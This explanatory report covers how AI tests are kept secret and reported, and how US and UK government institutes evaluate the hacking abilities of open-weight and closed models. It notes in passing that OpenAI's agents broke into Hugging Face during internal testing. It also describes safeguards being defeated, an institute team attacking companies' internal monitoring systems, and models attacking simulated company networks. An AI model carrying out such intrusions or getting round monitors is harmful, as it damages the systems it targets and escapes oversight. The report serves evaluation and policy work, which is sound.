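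| Items | Everyone for a few harmless examples; trusted bodies for the rest | Contamination or dangerous content |
| Answers | Trusted bodies until the tester retires the test, or permanently if they are dangerous | Answers are what a model gains most from memorising |
| Scoring code | Everyone, if it contains no answers and is hard to exploit | Models or developers could look for loopholes |
| Transcripts | Everyone, once the tester has removed sensitive parts; otherwise trusted bodies | They can reveal all of the above |

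Of all the parties that might see a test, the developer is the one for which it is hardest to decide how much to share. The developer needs to know how its model failed, but if it receives all the questions and answers, it can train the next model on them. A tester can show the developer a few representative failures and keep the rest of the test private.

### Comparing public and held-out questions

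Keeping some questions private also lets testers check for contamination. Suppose a tester publishes 200 questions and holds back another 200. A model answers 170 of the public questions correctly (85%) and 150 of the held-out ones (75%), a gap of 10 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is √(0.85 × 0.15/200 + 0.75 × 0.25/200), or about 4 points. The 95% interval runs from about 2 to 18 points, so the gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

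A real gap can occur without contamination if the held-out questions are harder. The best precaution is to write all 400 questions first and then divide them at random. If the tester wrote the held-out questions later, an older model can help show whether they are harder. Suppose a model whose training ended before the test's publication scores 70% on the public questions and 62% on the held-out ones. It cannot have memorised either set, so its 8-point gap must come from difficulty or chance. If the held-out questions were harder for the newer model by the same amount, only about 2 points of its gap could be due to contamination.

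Rewritten questions can also hide contamination if they are easier than the originals. Anthropic's models may have done better on the rewritten CharXiv questions because these were slightly easier, which would have offset any advantage the models had from remembering the originals. Anthropic also found many of the images from another test, MMMU-Pro, in its training data, but could not readily write equally hard replacements for most of the questions. It left MMMU-Pro out of its report, which was sensible because nobody could tell what the scores meant.

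The held-out set has to be fairly large. With 50 questions in each set, the same 10-point gap would have an interval from about −6 to 26, which is too wide to show whether the gap is real. ISED Canada argues that testers may need to withhold most of a test, since developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training, but it says the amount to withhold is still unsettled.

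Testing a closed model can leak held-out questions, because the developer receives every question sent through its interface. The developer may promise not to store them, as OpenAI does for some testers, but the tester has to trust that promise. Keeping questions secret is easier with an open-weight model, because the tester can run it on their own machine without sending the questions to anyone.

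### Canary strings, fresh questions and sealed exams

The remedies address different harms. Held-out sets and sharing among vetted parties help at least partly with all three, but the public cannot check the questions that stay secret.

| Remedy | Contamination | Dangerous content | Optimising for the test | Can outsiders check the questions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out set | Prevents it while the set stays secret | Keeps it private | Helps partly, since the format is known | Only the public ones |
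| Canary string | Helps if developers cooperate | No help | No help | Yes |
| Fresh questions | Helps until developers train on them | No help | Helps partly | Yes, after each round |
| Sealed exam | Greatly reduces it for one exam | No help if everything is published later | Helps considerably | Yes, afterwards |
| Sharing among vetted parties | Helps unless someone leaks | Keeps it private | Helps considerably | Only vetted parties |

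A canary string is a unique series of characters that a test's creators put in its files. Developers can remove any document that contains the string from their training data, and if a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on one of the files. This method takes little effort, but it fails if a developer ignores the string or if someone copies the questions to another website without it. OpenAI also recommends protecting test files with a password, which keeps out the programs that collect web pages for training.

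Testers can also keep writing new questions. LiveBench, for example, bases its questions on recent information that older models could not have trained on. This takes continual work, and scores from different months are comparable only if the questions are equally hard.

Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose a sealed exam modelled on school olympiads:

1. The organisers publish the rules, including the format of answers, the time limits and the scoring method, but not the types of task.
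2. They collect and check tasks from outside contributors, then seal them. They publish a hash, a short code calculated from the sealed file. Anyone who later calculates a different code from the file will know that someone has changed it.
3. Developers submit their models and cannot alter them afterwards.
4. The organisers run every model with the same harness.
5. They publish the results, tasks and scoring code.

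In a sealed exam, each developer submits only one version of its model before seeing the tasks, so it can't prepare for particular questions or choose the best of several official scores. Cruz and Aji cite a study that found one company had tried up to 27 private versions of a model on a popular leaderboard before releasing one. A developer entering a sealed exam could still compare versions on other tests.

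So far this is only a proposal. An exam with a handful of tasks might favour whichever models happen to be good at them, and contributors would have to do a lot of confidential work for little reward. The evidence would also be weaker for closed models. The organisers can run an open-weight model themselves, but have to take a closed developer's word that the model behind its interface has not changed. Cruz and Aji therefore recommend reporting results for open-weight and closed models separately.

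Publishing hazardous test questions could be as harmful after the test as before it. Cruz and Aji suggest delaying publication of such material or redacting it. Detailed weapons questions are better kept secret permanently, though testers can share them with vetted parties such as government institutes. Sharing them with more parties allows more checks on the test but also raises the risk of a leak.

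### Reporting tests that must stay secret

Testers who cannot publish their questions can still report much about the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, developed with advice from 23 experts. Under these criteria, a report should explain what danger each test concerns, how many questions it has, who wrote and checked the answers, how the testers elicited the model's best performance, and how well human experts did.

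Each report should also include at least one sample question and answer, with dangerous details blacked out, and state whether it is typical of the test. In one illustration, the name of the pathogen and most of the procedure are missing, but readers can still see that answering the question requires a detailed laboratory plan rather than a simple fact. A developer that has to leave out information can show it to an independent party, such as a government institute, and publish that party's statement about it.

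McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to say in advance what score would rule a dangerous ability in or out. In their example, a score below 60% on a test of laboratory problem-solving is strong evidence that the model lacks expert ability, while a higher score means more testing is needed. A developer that states the threshold in advance cannot quietly change it after seeing the result. OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss had no published threshold of this kind.

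In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard, which all three reports predated. Of the 23 criteria the researchers counted, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, fully describing the elicitation and stating what evidence would disprove the conclusions. All three researchers had helped write the standard, but they explained their judgements and asked the companies to comment.

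An example from Reed and colleagues shows how much the way results are reported can change a reader's understanding. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, they found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and might have equalled them on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

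OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which they had to choose one correct answer. SecureBio, the non-profit that designed the test, later used the version it recommends, in which a model has to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Readers of OpenAI's report could easily have concluded that o3 was no better at virology, when the single-answer version may have been too easy to reveal the improvement.

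However, a developer could satisfy every STREAM criterion and still use a bad test, because the criteria cover only the quality of the report. STREAM gives outsiders the information to criticise a test, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will.

### The objection that nobody can check a secret test

Cruz and Aji argue that outsiders struggle to interpret or learn from a change in a score without the tasks and details of the method. The history of SWE-bench Verified supports their argument. Three experts had reviewed every problem before OpenAI published the benchmark, but many flaws remained. A secret test reviewed just as carefully could have as many. A confidence interval would not reveal them, because it accounts for the choice of questions but assumes that the scoring is correct.

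Testers can hire auditors without publishing anything. The audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro relied on five or six engineers for each problem, and engineers could do the same work under a confidentiality agreement. But the LessWrong author audited SWE-bench Pro without an invitation, and nobody could do that with a secret test.

Testers can also publish a random sample of the questions. If reviewers found serious mistakes in 15 out of 50, they could estimate that about 30% of all the test's questions were flawed, with a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 44%. This works only if the sample is random, since a tester who picks the examples will probably pick good ones.

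Publishing test questions after a delay lets outsiders check them all and recalculate old scores. A hash published before the test can prove that the questions have not been changed, though not that they were good. But by the time anyone finds a mistake, the developer may have already released the model based on the score.

None of these replies fully works for tests that are too dangerous to ever publish, including classified US government benchmarks. Auditors can examine such a test and publish a statement, which is most useful if it lists what they checked and how many mistakes they found. A government that has inspected the questions can reasonably rely on the results, but the public has much less reason to, especially when the developer wrote the test, ran it on its own model and reported that the model was safe.

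## How government institutes test open and closed models

A government institute that keeps its test questions secret has less of a conflict of interest than a developer that does the same, because the institute tests models built by others. UK AISI and the US institute CAISI have published detailed assessments of this kind. They need the developer's agreement to test a closed model before release. They can test an open-weight model without permission once its weights are public, but by then attackers can download the weights too.

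| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | An agreement with the developer | None |
| Usual start | Before release | At release |
| Version tested | Often one with some safeguards turned off | The public version, which the institute can also retrain |
| Hardware | The developer's | The institute's own or rented machines |
| Secrecy of the questions | The developer's computers receive them | They can stay with the institute |
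| Who can act on the findings | The developer, by repairing or delaying the model | Mostly users and people who defend computer networks |

Even a test before release can come too late. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) points out that during internal testing at OpenAI, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face before any outside review of a finished model would have begun.

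### CAISI's agreements with five developers

CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026.

Under the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test models before and after release. Developers often give it versions with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other government agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. By 5 May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

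CAISI has published detailed reports on several Chinese open-weight models, comparing them with American closed models. It publishes much less about what it finds in closed models before their release. This is partly because developers expect confidentiality when they share an unreleased model, while nobody can impose it on a tester who downloads public weights.

The agreements are voluntary. Meta had not joined by late June 2026, when the White House publicly urged it to submit its models for review (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). The White House also has a newer voluntary framework for reviewing closed models, which reportedly does not cover open ones (The Next Web).

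CAISI's independence came into question in November, by which time it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office as well. Its independence matters because it compares American models with Chinese ones, and readers need to believe that it would publish an unwelcome result.

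### UK AISI's arrangements

UK AISI also relies on voluntary access. In April 2024 it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them. By the end of that year, the two institutes had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. AISI signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025. In May 2026, on the day CAISI announced its three new agreements, AISI began working with Microsoft on tests of safeguards and dangerous abilities.

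Some of this work would be impossible without the developer's help. For example, one of UK AISI's teams attacks the monitoring systems that AI companies use internally, which no outsider could reach through a public product. The institute can retrain open-weight models itself. In October 2026 it reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but its effect did not necessarily last after fine-tuning.

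UK AISI had studied more than 30 leading systems by late 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute uses automatically scored questions, longer written tasks, simulated networks, attacks by human experts and studies of how much a model helps people. In one such study, people without a scientific background wrote plans for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds that a plan was feasible were 4.7 times higher for those who used AI models than for those who had only the internet.

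The institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, but some systems took far more work than others. For certain kinds of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to defeat one model's safeguards as to defeat those of a model released six months earlier. The institute does not publish the details of its most dangerous tasks, so outsiders have to trust its scoring.

### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

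Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers it controlled, so Z.ai never saw the test questions.

Running someone else's model can introduce mistakes that make it look worse than it is. CAISI used a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve the same version to its customers. To check its setup, CAISI repeated two public tests for which Z.ai had published scores and got matching results. Contaminated questions can still work for this check, since the aim is only to match the developer's score. CAISI also used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics. Without it, scores on those tests were 5% to 10% lower.

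Private tests let CAISI check Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 was 6 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-bench Verified, but 36 points behind on PortBench. Contamination of the public test would produce this pattern, but so would a private test that is harder in ways that favour GPT-5.5.

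CAISI tested safeguards separately. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI added prompts known to defeat safeguards. However, it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI calls these results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone who runs it can remove its refusals.

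### UK AISI's estimate of the gap

In July 2026, UK AISI published its first estimate of how many months open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the release date of a new open-weight model with that of the earlier closed model that performs about as well.

The main test had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking weak encryption. UK AISI chose these from a set of 96 so that it could compare the results with older ones. It rated 18 of these 70 tasks as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

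At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

The second test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 computers and a 32-step route through them. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model started with access to the network. According to TechInformed, the stages include stealing passwords, moving between machines, tampering with the company's software and finally copying out its data. Models usually had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

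GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stopped making progress. On average it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not a leading model. UK AISI gives these results less weight because it has few simulated networks and many short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stops making progress because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

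UK AISI therefore estimated the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months. Its unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025 had produced an estimate of six to ten months.

The open-weight models were also cheaper at the developers' advertised prices.

| Closed and open-weight model | One 100-million-token attempt on the network | Average short task that both always solved |
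|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude Opus 4.5. The extra attempts help only if the cheaper model sometimes succeeds, and on the simulated network it usually stopped early. Actual costs may differ because UK AISI did not run the open-weight models on their developers' own services.

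### The joint study of Kimi K3

On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3. Moonshot AI had released the model a week earlier but not yet its weights, so it could still have withheld them. Government institutes have rarely reported on an open-weight model at that stage.

They first measured exploit development with ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It has 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix, and builds the most powerful exploit it can. Scoring software checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses.

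The second test, The Last Ones, had the same limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. The table shows the institutes' results. The exact ExploitBench scores come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that let the model run any program | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
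| Steps completed on the network | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the full network attack in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models had already done so, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of their ten attempts. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate of about 2% to 40%, based on the Wilson interval. The number of steps completed is only a rough measure of progress because later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 has done less than half of the work.

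UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The safeguards on Moonshot AI's service did not stop the model from attempting either kind of task. The institutes had turned off the American models' filters to measure those models' full ability, but did not need to do this for Kimi K3.

### What testers found after the weights came out

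After Kimi K3's weights became public, the security company Irregular ran the model on its own machines. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in the company's set of multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model had scored zero on that set, and closed models first solved some of it in early 2026. On a harder set, in which models must find new flaws in real software, Kimi K3 made progress but solved nothing.

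UK AISI later tested Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026), published on 8 December, compares it with the leading closed model of June on three new simulated networks with stronger security than The Last Ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results in detail.

| Network | What makes it difficult | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
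|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Antivirus on every machine and restricted ways to log in | Completed 3 of 10 attempts | Completed 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | The model starts outside, with no passwords, and can reach only one vulnerable website | Completed 1 of 10 | Completed none, but reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | No known way in | Completed none of 12 | Completed none of 12 |

With so few attempts, the small differences between the models are not meaningful, but UK AISI could not rule out a modest real difference. Each successful Kimi attempt on Doing Life Advanced cost about $42. Kimi refused none of the tasks, whereas UK AISI had turned off safeguards on Claude Mythos 5.

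*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports Moonshot AI's claim that it cut hacking data from the model before releasing the weights. If so, the model still kept much of its hacking ability. The cut may have affected exploit development more than network attacks, but UK AISI did not test exploit development this time. The institute also ran Kimi through an interface, so testing the downloaded weights would be a useful check.

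### Are these comparisons fair?

Turning off the closed models' filters makes sense for comparing what the models can do, but the results describe models that ordinary customers cannot use. For an attacker, the more relevant comparison might be between an open-weight model and the closed models as sold, with their filters on. That gap would be smaller, and the open-weight model might even score higher despite its lower underlying ability.

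Turning off a model's filters does not remove its trained refusals, which CAISI left in place for every model in its assessment of GLM-5.2. This could lower the scores of a closed model that refuses often, whereas GLM-5.2 hardly ever refused on the exploit tasks.

Other choices probably made the open-weight models look weaker. UK AISI says its July study probably underestimated them slightly because it did not try to tune its prompts and tools to them. Nobody in these studies fine-tuned a model for hacking, as an attacker with the weights could. Doing so may have made little difference, since gpt-oss's score hardly rose when OpenAI tried it.

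AISI has found that token limits also affect how capable models appear and how fast the leading models seem to improve. In the July study, it repeated the short tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones. This makes the four-to-five-month result for short tasks fairly robust. The study gave each model the same token limit, but giving each the same budget in dollars could also be fair, and would let GLM-5.2 use almost twice as many tokens as Claude Opus 4.6.

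The comparison of Kimi K3 with American models is less complete. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model. Even with the weights, an institute would need a lot of hardware to run Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, about seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Shen (2026) notes in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes also did not name the American models whose results they averaged. Readers therefore cannot match the result to a release date and calculate a lag themselves.

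CAISI also placed Kimi K3 on a single scale of hacking ability, which it uses to compare models given different tests. The method comes from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results and converts them to points, so that 400 more points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points above it has a 91% chance.

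The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's hacking ability. For most models, CAISI estimated that number from several kinds of task, but for Kimi K3 it had only ExploitBench. A model that is much worse at attacking browsers than at other hacking tasks would get too low a rating from ExploitBench alone. The institutes acknowledge that their estimate for Kimi K3 is less certain and give it a wider margin of error.

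The same test can give different scores for the same model. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 reports a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with an error of 0.9 points, but the joint study two weeks later reports 24.4%. This three-point difference is large compared with the eight-point gap between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but it hardly affects the conclusion that Kimi K3 was well behind the American models, which scored 44 points higher than it did.

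### The lag as time for defenders to prepare

UK AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. Companies with access to a closed model that is much better at hacking can use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. They need to finish before an open-weight model of similar ability gives attackers the same help without the developer's controls.

Estimates of the lag depend on the test and the models compared. The table includes a separate estimate from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

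| Source | Open-weight model | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, several tests combined | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking, several tests combined | 6–7 months |
| Faisal, reporting UK AISI's results | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new simulated networks | About 4.5 months |

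The two institutes used different tasks but matched GLM-5.2 with the same closed model, Claude Opus 4.6, which is reassuring. It is less clear whether open-weight models lag more in hacking than in general ability. CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 suggest a smaller lag in hacking, but Epoch AI found an average lag of only four months in general ability since January 2026, less than Barry's figure for hacking.

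Defenders may have less time than these figures suggest. They have to get access to the closed model, find flaws in their own systems and install fixes, and the last step alone takes many organisations months. Government tests before release can give some extra warning, if the institute is allowed to share it.

The five-month lag is not a reliable way to predict when an open-weight model will match a future closed release, because each estimate comes from a handful of models and AI abilities do not improve smoothly. UK AISI said in July that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with Claude Mythos 5 on the new networks, so the lag held despite that jump, but it might not hold after the next one.

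A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability. Suppose the length of the hacking tasks that the best closed models can complete doubles every d months, and open-weight models are L months behind. The closed models can then complete tasks 2^(L/d) times as long. With a lag of eight months and a doubling time of eight months, the ratio is 2. If the lag falls to six months but the doubling time falls to four, the ratio rises to about 2.8. UK AISI has found that the doubling time is getting shorter, so open-weight models could be falling further behind in ability even if the lag in months is shrinking.

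The lag also depends on decisions that trends cannot capture, such as whether a developer delays releasing its weights, withholds them or removes dangerous material from the training data. It might also depend on access to closed models. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 was weak at developing exploits because Moonshot AI had trained it on outputs from Anthropic's models, whose filters block advanced hacking. A US official had accused Moonshot AI of such copying. If this explanation is right, better filters on closed models could slow open-weight ones. Irregular's explanation is that Kimi K3 knows enough about hacking but is less reliable over long tasks. Neither explanation has been tested directly. Kimi K3.1 Pro's strong results on long network attacks fit Irregular's explanation only if Moonshot AI had improved reliability on long tasks within three months.

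Meanwhile, the best closed models have improved. Kovacs (2026) reported on 2 December, in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult network UK AISI has built. According to Faisal, UK AISI expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's closed models during 2027. That range is wide enough to be plausible, but the forecast is based on the same short history.

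### Joint testing between countries

Differences between institutes' methods can affect scores as much as differences between models. CAISI notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, software and token limits. A government that compared one institute's score for an open-weight model with another's for a closed model could therefore misjudge the gap between the models.

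The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings government institutes together to work on such problems. In a joint exercise in July 2025, its members worked on ways to test AI agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information. The network discussed points of agreement and open questions about evaluation in February 2026, and met in Seoul that July to continue work on best practice. Open-weight models are well suited to joint exercises because every institute can run an identical copy without asking the developer. If the institutes' scores differ, the cause must be their methods or chance.

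China, where most of the best open-weight models come from, was not among the network's founding members in 2024. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping promoted a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Chatham House describes as a rival to American-led efforts. Western institutes can test Chinese models without China's cooperation once the weights are published. Testing them before release, while the developer can still make changes, requires the kind of access that CAISI has negotiated only with American companies.

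## Laws and government programmes that treat open and closed models differently

CAISI can test American models before release only if their developers agree, because no federal law requires companies to submit models for testing. The White House's newer review programme is also voluntary, and it covered only closed models when officials presented it to companies in August 2026. California, New York and the European Union base their rules mainly on how much computing power was used to train a model. If a model is above their thresholds, its developer keeps its main safety duties even if it publishes the weights. China's binding rules mostly cover public services that run on a model, so they do little to restrict the publication of weights.

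| Regime | Models covered | Who does the testing | What becomes public | Effect of publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US framework, August 2026 | Closed models with leading abilities that threaten national security | Federal officials, if the developer volunteers | Nothing so far | Exempts the model |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The developer | A safety framework and a report on each model | No exemption |
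| EU, ordinary general-purpose models | Models below the systemic-risk level | Nobody has to | A summary of the training data | Removes some paperwork |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Usually those trained with more than 10^25 operations | The developer, often with outside evaluators | Summaries, where needed | No exemption |
| China | Services offered to the public | The company offering the service | A list of registered services | Little direct effect |

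### From the NTIA report to the June 2026 order

In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. He also asked for a study of models with public weights, which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published in 2024. NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology, and concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting them. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence and to be ready to act if the risks grew.

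President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open-weight releases and left the choice between open and closed to developers.

The administration became more involved after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave several agencies 60 days to set up a testing process and a voluntary framework for developers.

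The testing process uses classified benchmarks to measure how well models can hack. A model that scores above a set threshold counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models cross it. NIST, the parent agency of CAISI, has only an advisory role. The benchmarks cover only hacking, so a model dangerous mainly in biology could fall outside the order.

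The framework was to let developers do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. Work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

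The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, and the public may have to wait longer. The order also states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for releasing a model. It does not mention open or closed models.

Classified benchmarks have the same advantages and drawbacks as other secret tests. For example, a university that downloaded an open-weight model could not measure it against the government's threshold. The order does let agencies share their assessments with researchers "as appropriate".

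### The August framework

Officials presented the framework to AI companies at the White House on 4 August. Most public information about it comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings. They told Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that it defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define the last two terms. The framework excludes open models and includes a statement that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release.

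Several groups of officials take part in the review, rather than a single agency. During the 30 days, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Employees' access is also limited, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to include the developer's own staff. Such a limit would be unusual, since most proposals for regulating AI contain little about how companies use their models before release.

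Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. This makes the results more relevant to the finished product, but the review misses dangers that arise earlier in development. For example, it would not have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

### How voluntary the review is

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now effectively licenses closed models. It mainly cites events shortly after the June order. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. In July, Axios reported that the administration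 had approved a wider launch.

These events are good evidence that the government can delay a closed model, because OpenAI said publicly that it had planned an open launch. They are weaker evidence that the framework itself is compulsory, because they all came before it. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but mainly objects that officials could use the same power secretly against companies they dislike.

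The government would have much less power over an open-weight model than over a closed one. It could ask the developer to postpone publication, but if it acted ten days after the weights came out, as it did after signing the June order, thousands of people might already have copies.

### Attempts to publish the framework

Defenders of the framework's secrecy mainly cite national security and the framework's unfinished state, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works. The distinction is useful because a model could be trained on leaked test questions, but not on a description of who reviews it and for how long.

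In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had already requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. On 1 September, the non-profit sued four federal bodies for the text, the names of the participating companies and the framework's legal basis, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

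On 30 October, the government refused to release anything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that it did so despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September. The refusal came with an index of the withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes:

- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July
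- a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government cites as its record of the legal authority
- 28 emails and letters, sent between 25 June and 17 September, telling AI companies which partners could use a covered model before its release

The earliest of these messages dates from the day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, and more than a month before the framework was finished. So the government seems to have been approving early users before it had settled the rules. The government says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists.

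Secrecy is a particular problem for developers who were not in the meetings. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small company might publish its weights because it has heard that open models are exempt, without being able to read the exemption.

### Whether the exemption will last

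Officials told companies at the August meeting that they might extend the framework to open-weight models. *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 13 August 2026) relayed a WIRED report that this would happen once open models matched the leading closed ones.

In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the models covered by the framework as unknown to the public. Neither the original text nor any revision is public, so outsiders cannot confirm whether the exemption has changed. On 2 December, Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, was asking Congress to protect access to open-weight models.

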